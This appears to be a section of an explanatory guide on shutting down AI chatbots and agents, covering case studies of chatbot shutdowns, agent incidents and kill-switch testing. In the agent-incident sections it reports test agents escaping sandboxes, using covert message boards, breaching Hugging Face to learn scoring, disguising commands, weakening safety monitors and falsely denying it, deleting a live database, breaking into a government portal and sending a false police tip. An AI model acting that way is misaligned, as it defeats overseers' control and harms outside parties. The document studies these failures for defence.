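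The argument for a government-held switch is that some harms affect people who have no contract with either company. Lieu compares such a switch to recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. In its statement on the June order, Anthropic also supports a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that the process is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

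However, a government usually knows less than either company and has to act through the vendor's switch, so its mistakes spread as widely as the vendor's. In June, one report led to a worldwide withdrawal, and customers waited 19 days. Defined thresholds, written reasons and a fast appeal would reduce the risk of another such order, but they would slow the response to a real emergency unless the law allowed a brief stop while officials examined the evidence.

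An operator can settle some of this in its contracts. The shop should ask its platform vendor how to stop a single agent, whom to call at night and how quickly that person can act. It should also ask both the platform vendor and the model provider how much notice they give before withdrawing a service, and what the shop's software will receive when the service ends. If the vendor can't stop one agent on request, the shop should keep the refund token in its own gateway.

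## How companies shut down failing customer-service chatbots

A company that controls its own kill switch still has to decide to use it. Customer-service chatbots provide a public record of such decisions because customers post screenshots of bad answers and reporters follow up. Most of these bots could only answer questions, so they did harm through what they told people.

Response time and exposure time are easy to confuse. Response time runs from the day a fault becomes public to the day the company switches something off. Exposure time ends on the same day but starts with the first known harm, so it includes any period before anyone noticed the fault. News coverage usually gives dates but rarely the hour.

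| Chatbot | First known harm | Became public | Switched off | What was switched off | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa, eating-disorder charity | October 2022 | About 29 May 2023 | 30 May 2023 | Whole bot | Web resources; the helpline was closing |
| Chevrolet of Watsonville, car dealer | A Saturday in December 2023 | Same day | Next day | Whole bot, for one dealer | Not reported |
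| DPD, parcel delivery | About 18 January 2024 | 18 January 2024 | By 20 January 2024 | The AI part | Human staff and the rest of the chat service |
| Air Canada | 11 November 2022 | 14 February 2024 | By 16 February 2024, apparently | Whole bot | Not reported |
| MyCity, New York City | Not known; launched autumn 2023 | March 2024 | By 4 February 2026 | Whole bot | The city's website |
| Cursor, coding software | April 2025 | April 2025 | Never | Nothing | AI replies got a label |
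| Olive, Woolworths supermarkets | Not known | February 2026 | By early March 2026 | A few scripted lines | Not reported |
| Meta's support assistant | 17 April 2026 | 31 May 2026 | 31 May 2026, by Meta's account | The AI support tool | No human contact for some users |
| Who Gives A Crap, toilet paper | About early July 2026 | Early July 2026 | July 2026 | Whole agent | Not reported |
| Revolut, banking app | August 2026 | August 2026 | No shutdown reported | Nothing reported | Not applicable |

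Six of the cases have dates precise enough to compare the two durations.

| Chatbot | Response time | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | 2 days or less | About 15 months |
| Tessa | About a day | 7 to 8 months |
| Meta | Same day | 44 days |
| MyCity | About 22 months | At least 22 months |
| DPD | 2 days or less | 2 days or less |
| Chevrolet of Watsonville | About a day | About a day |

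The two differ most at Air Canada, where almost all of the 15 months passed before the case became public. Meta's assistant is unusual because it could take actions as well as answer questions. Attackers got it to reset passwords on as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts, according to All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password*. The method spread on the messaging service Telegram on 31 May, according to Krebs on Security (2026), and Meta disabled the tool that day. Users reported further losses two days later, so the end date can be disputed.

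### Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot belonging to the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the fullest account. Researchers built Tessa to give only prewritten replies. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran it, added a feature that could generate new ones. NEDA's chief executive says Cass never told the charity, while Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, says the change was part of the contract.

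Tessa stayed online after two reports of bad answers. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder charity, complained that Tessa had told her to eat "healthy" snacks instead of chips, and that wording soon disappeared. Early in 2023 NEDA reported another bad answer, which Rauws says Cass dealt with right away.

In late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It advised her to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Maxwell posted about the exchange and sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa down less than 24 hours later.

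NEDA's response time was excellent, but its exposure time depends on whether the snack advice and the later answers count as the same fault. Rauws says the snack advice came from the prewritten script and only the later answers came from the new feature, although the researchers deny writing that advice. If the faults are separate, the known exposure shrinks from seven months to a few days. Either way, NEDA had two earlier warnings, and each led to one answer being fixed without a wider check of the bot.

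The shutdown came two days before 1 June, when NEDA had planned for Tessa to replace its helpline staff. Fortune (2023) found it unclear who would now answer the helpline. The charity still offered a screening tool and a list of resources, but no way to talk to anyone.

### Air Canada

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The bot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and then asked for a partial refund.

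According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer on 5 February 2023. Three days later a representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund and argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. On 14 February 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

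The reporter Ashley Belanger could not find the chatbot on the airline's website that Friday. In *Air Canada must honor refund policy invented by airline's chatbot*, Belanger infers that the airline had disabled it, but Air Canada did not confirm this. The airline may have removed the bot earlier or corrected its answer during 2023, so the wrong answer was online for at most 15 months. A member of staff knew about it a year before the ruling. Acting on Moffatt's email could have saved that year, while a faster response to publicity would have saved at most two days.

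### New York's MyCity bot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners find the rules that applied to them. In March 2024 reporters showed that its answers would lead businesses to break the law. For example, it told them they could take a cut of employees' tips and refuse cash. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city added disclaimers, corrected some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would answer. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the rest.

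New York City had known of the danger. Its small-business commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned Air Canada's case in a recorded panel discussion and added, "That can't happen to government" (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active*, 2024).

The disclaimers told users not to treat the answers as legal advice, but the bot's purpose was to tell businesses what the law required. Brent Arnold, a lawyer quoted in CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability*, similarly argues that a warning prominent enough to protect a company would leave customers with little reason to use its chatbot.

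New York City's chatbot was still running when the administration that launched it left office. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings, at a cost of about half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the 2024 reporting on its wrong answers and suggested cutting it. The city had taken it down by 4 February. The wrong answers helped end the bot, but only after a new administration that had not promised to make it work took over.

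### Embarrassing faults and quiet ones

These cases suggest that companies act fast when a chatbot's failure is embarrassing and slowly when its answers are wrong in ways that are hard to notice. To test this, the failures can be divided into loud ones, which a stranger can see in a screenshot, and quiet ones, which a reader can notice only by knowing the right answer. Meta's case fits neither group because it was an attack on accounts.

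Companies quickly learned of faults that users publicized. On a Saturday, Chris White, a software engineer, got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to write computer code and posted the result. Others joined in, and one got it to agree to sell a car for $1. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that an automatic alert about unusual traffic reached the head of Fullpath, the chatbot's supplier, that Sunday. Fullpath then shut the chatbot down for that dealer.

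After DPD's chatbot swore at a customer and criticised the company, DPD said it had "immediately disabled" the AI element and blamed a system update from the day before, according to Fortune (2024). Woolworths' chatbot, Olive, talked to callers about its mother, and the company removed those lines within weeks at most.

The other six faults were quiet. Even Tessa's diet advice might "sound benign to the general listener", as Maxwell put it. Once these faults became public, the responses varied widely:

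- NEDA switched off its bot within about a day, and Air Canada's bot was gone within two. Who Gives A Crap's agent had confirmed a price that was double the real one because of a typo in a company email. The company said it had "immediately shut down" the agent, as Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, reports.
- New York kept its bot for 22 months. Cursor's bot invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, and some customers reported cancelling, according to Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*. The company apologised, labelled its AI replies and kept using them. Revolut's automated support quoted a £55 cancellation fee when the fee was zero, and Subscription Insider's *Revolut AI Misfires as Subscribers Try to Downgrade After Plan Change* mentions no shutdown.

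The rule therefore doesn't describe response time, since half of the quiet faults led to a fast shutdown. It describes exposure time better. The dealer's and DPD's faults lasted a day or two, while Air Canada's and perhaps Tessa's lasted for months. Fullpath's alert helps explain the difference. A crowd of pranksters triggered it, and a bot that misquotes a fare to one customer at a time doesn't attract such crowds.

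Publicity seems to matter more than the kind of fault. NEDA and Air Canada each kept their bot online after a private complaint with screenshots, but both bots were gone within about two days of publicity. Differences between organisations can't explain this, because each comparison is within one organisation. However, the screenshots Maxwell published of NEDA's bot were also more alarming than those Ostroff had sent privately.

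Ten cases from the news cannot show how quickly companies usually act. News coverage also distorts the comparison between loud and quiet faults. Suppose 100 companies have a bot with a quiet fault, such as misquoting a price. If 90 notice it within a week and correct it, and reporters find the other ten a year later, readers would see only the slow companies. Coverage of loud faults is less biased in this way, because customers post about them before even a fast company can react.

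Unpublicised shutdowns may be common. Stacker's *Why 74% of AI customer service chatbots are pulled offline after launch* (2026) estimates, from a survey of 2,527 business decision-makers, that more than half of companies have already taken their support chatbot offline and restarted it. The ten cases show that a company can shut down a chatbot within a day, and that a chatbot can keep giving a wrong answer for a year after staff learn of it.

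### Why companies chose the whole bot or nothing

Six of the ten operators apparently took the whole bot or tool offline, and two are not known to have switched off anything. Only DPD and Woolworths removed the faulty part and kept the rest, and in both cases that part was probably already separate. DPD could disable its AI element and leave the rest of its chat service running. Woolworths' bot, Olive, made remarks about its mother that probably came from an old script triggered by anything resembling a birthdate, according to Switzer's *When AI goes wrong*. Woolworths could delete those lines, but this did not fix Olive's pricing errors, which had a different cause.

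When a chatbot generates its answers, the operator can't fix a mistake by deleting a scripted line. The model may repeat the mistake in other words, and one bad answer doesn't show which others are wrong, as NEDA learned from Tessa's second and third failures. An operator that doesn't know how far a fault extends has good reason to shut down the whole chatbot first.

Some operators also can't turn off a single feature, or don't know that they can. Asking Cass to turn off Tessa's generative feature might have restored the prewritten version that the researchers had tested, but NEDA says it didn't know the feature existed. Fullpath, as the supplier, had more options. It shut down the bot of one dealer out of the several hundred that used its chatbots. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords, Gave Free Access to ChatGPT* reports that about a day after the first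 posts, testers found that Fullpath's bots refused questions unrelated to cars.

The disruption from a full shutdown depends on who takes over the bot's work. Removing a chat window causes little disruption if the company also has a good website and enough staff. Cursor's bot was the first filter for support email, so without it every message would have gone to staff. If a bot handles 800 of a company's 1,000 daily enquiries and staff handle 200, switching it off makes the staff's workload five times as large. When Meta's assistant failed, some people who had lost their accounts could not reach a human, according to MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026).

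From 1 January 2027, Californians will have the right to speak to a human agent within 15 minutes or at an appointment within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). A company with enough agents for ordinary requests could still miss these deadlines on the day it switches off its chatbot.

### A topic switch for bereavement fares

Air Canada could have kept its chatbot and switched off one topic. Its chief information officer had described using the bot in snowstorms to tell passengers whether they had a seat on another flight, and a topic switch would have preserved that service. The airline would have needed four things:

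1. *A way to recognise the topic.* A customer might write "my grandmother died and I have to fly tomorrow" without using the word "bereavement", so a list of keywords would not be enough.
2. *A safe reply.* The faulty answer already linked to the page with the correct policy. The bot could have sent only that link and a phone number.
3. *Someone with authority to use the switch.* The representative who admitted the mistake on 8 February 2023 noted it for a later update. The airline needed a way for that message to reach a person who could turn the topic off the same day.
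4. *A check that it worked.* Staff could have asked about bereavement fares in 20 different ways and confirmed that the bot gave only the safe reply. They could also have searched old chats for other customers who had received the wrong answer.

As with any intent switch, the classifier would have missed some questions, and the bot would have given those customers its own answer. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it had. If the bot used prewritten answers, the airline could have corrected the sentence directly, without a classifier.

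None of this would have helped Moffatt, who had booked both flights by 16 November 2022, before anyone complained. To prevent that mistake, the airline would have had to compare the bot's answers with its own policy pages before launch. Ira Parghi, another lawyer quoted by CTV News, suggests that bots may need to avoid subjects that are too complicated or depend too much on individual discretion. For Air Canada, that could have meant launching the chatbot with answers about bereavement fares already switched off.

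## Agent incidents in which the stop came late or did not hold

An agent with tools can do its damage in seconds or carry on for weeks while nobody is looking, whereas a chatbot that misquotes a fare harms one customer at a time. The four stages of time to stop (noticing, deciding, propagating and settling) help to locate the delay. For example, when Summer Yue's agent was deleting her email, she noticed and decided to stop it within minutes, but her orders had no effect. The four incidents below, all from 2026, went wrong at other stages.

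| Incident | First unwanted action to noticing | Noticing to stopping | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | About two weeks | Nearly eight weeks | Deciding, and later noticing |
| PocketOS's database | Too late to matter | Nothing left to stop | None; the harm came from one request |
| Medicare data portal | Up to eight weeks | Agent had apparently finished | Noticing |
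| False police tip | Up to two months | Agent had already sent it | Noticing |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and meant each one to work alone. But the agents shared an internal service for installing software packages, and they found ways to use it to leave each other messages and reach the internet. In July they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

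Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report gives the chronology, with times in UTC.

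| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first message | Nothing, as far as is known |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet | One team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the package service | Took it offline, then brought a repaired version online |
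| 7 July | Began new test runs | Resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and built a new board | Nothing reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing reported |
| 19 July | Took control of some of OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping runs at 17:37 |

The sighting in late May did not lead to a decision. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or what the agents' messages meant.

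On 27 June the responders traced the network scan to the test and found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain why, but the activity may have looked like part of the test, which was about hacking.

Pausing would probably have cost much less than dealing with the incident. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts told Fortune the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million. If a day's pause had cost $100,000, an invented figure, it would have been worthwhile if it had more than a 2.5% chance of preventing a $4 million bill, even without counting the harm to Hugging Face. The staff on call could not have known these figures, but they knew that agents that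 were supposed to be isolated were communicating.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but OpenAI wrote "should have" in its own summary, published the same day.

### Why the repair did not hold

On 5 July the responders were dealing with an outage and a break-in to the package service. They fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, removed a password that the agents shared and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board. The repaired service went online at 01:16 on 6 July, although OpenAI's summary lists it under 8 July.

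The repair seemed to work at first. At 12:56 on 6 July, the service rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. Tests resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had internet access again, and at 16:01 they used a different feature of the same service to post the first message on a new board. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours.

OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about but left the conditions that made agents look for them. Every agent could still reach the package service, and the service could still reach the internet, so the repair had disabled particular tools without removing the capability. Agents also used a German wiki as a message board (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*), and no repair to OpenAI's own service could have closed that channel.

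The agents also still had a reason to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may have been impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The main model had been in training while the first board and the internet route existed. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising such channels, so deleting the messages did not remove the habit.

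A partial repair was even weaker because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way around the repair, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 86%. Copies of one model tend to fail in similar ways, so the true figure could be quite different. But once one agent had succeeded, it could use the board to tell the others.

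A stop that held would have kept the tests off until someone could explain what the agents had been doing, or would have cut the agents off from the package service. OpenAI blocked their access to the service while responding to the July alert and later removed the service from that research environment.

### How the attack ended

OpenAI did not end the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents' runs stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and activity fell. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July and announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

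The alert on 19 July came from a later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. Staff took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. During that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

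Extending the stop to every version took longer still. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which it had found in the meantime. An operator with many copies of a model needs a list of where they run to know when a stop is complete.

This account of the response comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues worked inside the company for six days and had over a thousand transcripts, so they provide independent evidence of what the agents did. Their work did not cover detection or remediation.

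### The new pause procedure

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure that followed. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it runs and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine its reasoning and actions. The procedure then has two time limits:

1. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up concerning activity.
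2. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Under the second limit, uncertainty should lead to a pause, whereas on 27 June staff left the test running because they were unsure. If the alert on 19 July had counted as one of the most severe, staff would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

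A large group of agents can still do a lot in an hour. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face recovered 17,613 agent actions from 9 to 13 July. Spread evenly over four to five days, that is about 150 to 180 an hour, and the peak rate must have been higher. The hour also starts only when the monitoring detects something.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Pausing the agents then would have protected Hugging Face but might have been too late for another victim, because agents ran code in an application on the cloud platform Modal 44 hours before they first extracted data from a Hugging Face server.

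The estimate also comes from replaying a known incident. OpenAI had used findings from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the replay is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar kind. Paging staff also does not guarantee a pause, as an alert reached them on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

Neither the technical report nor the August announcements give a false-alarm rate. If the system sent 40 severe alerts a day and 39 were false, checking each for the full 30 minutes would take 20 hours of work a day, and staff might start dismissing alerts out of habit. If they paused a run for every alert instead, researchers would press for a looser rule.

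The monitors also depend on accurate records. Forlini notes that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its actual goals. Wijk and colleagues found 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had disguised a command or its result. The tests were small, and the preparations remained visible. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the monitors use a different record.

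As of late August, OpenAI was still building tools to find and halt tests across the company, and software to end a test if nobody answers a page. An end goal was fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. Until those tools work, the procedure limits how long it takes to decide on a stop, but not how long the stop takes to reach all the tests, which was days in July.

Monitoring is required when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, use tools in training or tests. For the more capable Astra models, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored.

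Anthropic has automated more of the response. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. Nobody has to decide whether to stop the cases it recognises, but it also ends some harmless tasks.

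### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In late April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, described how a coding agent had deleted the company's live database. Crane had given the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in a test environment. According to Notebookcheck, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and did not stop to ask what to do.

The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. *AI Agent Deletes Startup’s Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says* (globalcommunityweekly) quotes Crane as saying that a single request deleted the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds, with no confirmation step. At first, the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. The disruption lasted over 30 hours, though PocketOS eventually got its data back,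 according to *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Crane blamed "systemic failures" in how AI companies connect agents to live systems. These details come largely from Crane's account.

The deletion took nine seconds. Someone already watching the screen with a finger on a kill switch would have needed 13 seconds to stop it, assuming five to understand the command, five to decide, two to press the button and one for the stop to take effect. The shop's manager pressed the button after 35 minutes, about 233 times as long as the deletion took, and OpenAI's hour is 400 times as long.

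Even those 13 seconds make the switch look more effective than it would have been. The agent only had to send one request, and Railway's systems did the rest. Killing the agent after that would not have cancelled the request, so the entire nine seconds belonged to the settling stage. A circuit breaker on the rate of actions would not have tripped, because it would have counted only one action.

The protection therefore had to be in place before the agent started. PointGuard AI's *AI Agent Deletes Production Database in Nine Seconds and Apologizes*, a security vendor's account, reports that the agent used an access token created for managing internet domains. The deletion would have failed if the token had been limited to that job. After its own agent's deletion, Replit similarly removed the agent's permission to modify live data.

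A delay would also have helped. If a host keeps deleted data recoverable for 24 hours, the customer has a day instead of nine seconds to notice a mistake, which would have been enough time even for the shop's manager. Unlike a confirmation prompt, a delay still works if someone approves the deletion by habit. Daily backups that the agent's token could not reach would have limited the loss to a day's records.

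### The Medicare portal and the false police tip

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the Australian government released to parliament to reconstruct an incident that nobody at OpenAI was watching for. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

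| Period | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days or more | OpenAI knew but had not told the agency |
| 10 to 11 September | 35½ hours | OpenAI's email sat unread in an inbox for public tip-offs |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | The agency checked the report and confirmed the weakness |

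OpenAI found the breach only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. A faster review might not have prevented any of the agent's actions, since the released timeline shows no sign that it returned after that morning. But the portal still had a weakness that anyone else could have used, and only the agency, Services Australia, could fix it. The agency confirmed the weakness 88 days after the breach, and for at least 29 of those days OpenAI knew about it and had said nothing. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay.

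Both sides could have saved time with little effort. OpenAI could have phoned the agency instead of emailing an inbox that staff checked once a day. An incident procedure therefore needs to cover whom to tell outside the company, particularly when an agent has damaged or exposed a system that the operator can't repair.

Anthropic had a similar delay over a much smaller action. In October 2026 it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the tip was marked as spam and that the police objected to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it.

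As with the database, no switch could have recalled the tip once the agent had sent it. If Anthropic had noticed earlier, it could have withdrawn the tip before an officer spent time on it. Prevention would have required a check before the agent submitted any form. A classifier that looks for escapes might have missed the submission, because filling in a form on a public website can look like ordinary browsing. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a broad stop that does not depend on recognising each harmful action.

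Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models. A company that monitors only its most capable models could miss this kind of incident. OpenAI's monitoring rule for training and tests covers only its most capable models.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Monitoring can also fail because an agent has changed it. In October 2026 ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" persistence in finishing a task, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

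An agent's motive for turning off a monitor matters less than the effect on stopping the agent. OpenAI's pause procedure begins with an alert, so if an agent turns off the monitor that would raise it, neither 30-minute limit starts. The false denial shows that asking the agent whether the monitor is on can't replace checking. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would make concealment from a monitor a reportable incident.

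The operator can protect monitoring settings in the same way as a kill switch's own setting, by keeping them out of the agent's reach. An agent that maintains software may need to edit many configuration files, so the monitoring settings need separate credentials.

The operator should also treat a silent monitor as an alarm. For example, the monitor could send the tool gateway a signal every minute, and the gateway could block the agent's tool calls after three missed signals. An agent that disabled the monitor would then lose its tools within about three minutes, even if nobody was on call. This check would miss an agent that only made the monitor less sensitive, because the signals would keep coming. To catch that, the operator can regularly feed the monitor a harmless imitation of a forbidden action and block the agent if no alert follows.

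## Why unused switches stop working, and how to test them

A kill switch can stop working without anyone tampering with it. It depends on names, settings, credentials and people, all of which change for reasons unrelated to stopping the agent. Suppose the shop tested its refund switch at launch and hasn't used it in the year since.

| What changed during the year | Effect on the switch | What a test would reveal |
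|---|---|---|
| Developers gave the agent a store-credit tool | The refund flag does not cover the new tool | Test customers still receive credit |
| An engineer renamed the agent | The blocking rule matches only the old name | The agent keeps working |
| A new release keeps a copy of each setting for an hour | The gateway goes on using the old value | Refunds continue long after the button press |
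| The stock program began using the agent's token | Revoking the token stops both programs | Stock updates fail |
| The web team moved the refund request form | The fallback sends customers to a missing page | Test customers get an error |
| A clean-up of permissions removed the duty manager's access | The dashboard rejects the button press | An "access denied" message |

A broken switch has no visible effect until someone needs it, whereas customers soon complain about a broken refund tool. An engineer who renames the agent may check that it still answers customers without checking that the switch still stops its refunds. The dashboard may not reveal the fault, because it can show the flag as "off" while refunds continue. Fallbacks can also break unnoticed because they run only when something else is off, so AWS advises operators to test them alongside the main path.

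Official reports on three failures in ordinary software describe what this kind of neglect can lead to.

### Knight Capital's reused flag

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC, the US securities regulator, traces the failure back to 2003 in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

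Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which a flag turned on. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and nobody retested the function.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused Power Peg's old flag to turn it on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work.

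On 1 August the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after the exchanges had filled the customers' orders. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

Knight had warnings and limits, but they could not stop the router. Between about 8:01 am and the market open at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not usually read such messages. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no software blocked orders when the account passed it. The main monitoring tool did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

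Staff searched for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, and the flag then turned on Power Peg there too. At the average loss of roughly $10 million a minute, disconnecting the router after ten minutes would have limited the total to about $100 million.

An agent's operator can make the same mistake by reusing a flag's name. Suppose the shop once had a flag called "express" that let the agent issue refunds without approval, and an engineer reuses the name for express delivery. When the new flag is turned on, any server still running the old code will start skipping approvals. Developers should delete a flag and its code together, never reuse the name, and check which version of the code every server is running. If something still goes wrong, staff should stop the agent before they try to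 fix the problem.

### Google's red button

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud services failed around the world. The fault was in Service Control, which checks whether each request is authorized and within its quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google Cloud customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report.

On 29 May Google added a new quota check to Service Control, along with a "red button" to turn it off. Engineers released the check region by region, but its code ran only when a particular kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the release. On 12 June a policy with blank fields entered the system and spread to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed everywhere.

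Engineers were investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. Google then took about 15 minutes to prepare the red button, which had existed for two weeks, and up to 15 more to roll it out to every region. The button worked. Google doesn't explain the delay, but a drill in those two weeks could have measured it. At the shop's rate of loss, 30 minutes would cost $36,000.

Google says a feature flag would have let engineers catch the fault before release, because they could have turned the check on for internal projects first. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025), a commentary on Google's report, finds it odd that the check had a red button but no feature flag, since engineers usually build red buttons on top of flags.

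Recovery took much longer in some large regions, up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. As copies of Service Control restarted there, they overloaded the database they depended on. Google had not made each copy wait for a random, increasing time before retrying, so engineers had to slow the restarts themselves. An agent can cause a similar surge when staff turn it back on and hundreds of waiting conversations resume together. The shop should restore its agent in batches and practise doing so.

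The outage also took down the system Google uses to tell customers about outages, which delayed the first notice by about an hour. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. If the shop's agent, alarm and kill switch all depend on one cloud provider, an outage there could disable the switch and hide the problem.

### Cloudflare's kill switch

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for other companies' websites, caused an outage of about 25 minutes on 5 December 2025 by using a kill switch. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it serves. Cloudflare (2025) reports that staff followed the written procedure and had used this switch several times before.

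The switch turns off one rule in the set that Cloudflare applies to each web request. Staff wanted to turn off a rule that ran an internal testing tool they didn't need at the time. Most rules do something simple, such as blocking or logging the request, but this one had the action "execute", which runs a second set of rules. Nobody had ever used the switch on a rule with that action.

The switch correctly skipped the rule, but the next piece of code looked for the results of the second set, found none and failed. That bug had been in the code for years. The change reached the whole network within about a minute, and affected websites returned errors for nearly every request until staff reversed the change.

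Past success with a switch is therefore weak evidence that it will work on something new. The shop may have turned off order lookups many times without trouble, but its orchestrator might copy a reference number from each refund into the confirmation email. With the refund tool off, there is no number to copy, and the program could crash in the middle of every conversation. The shop needs to test the switch on each kind of tool and check how the rest of the program responds.

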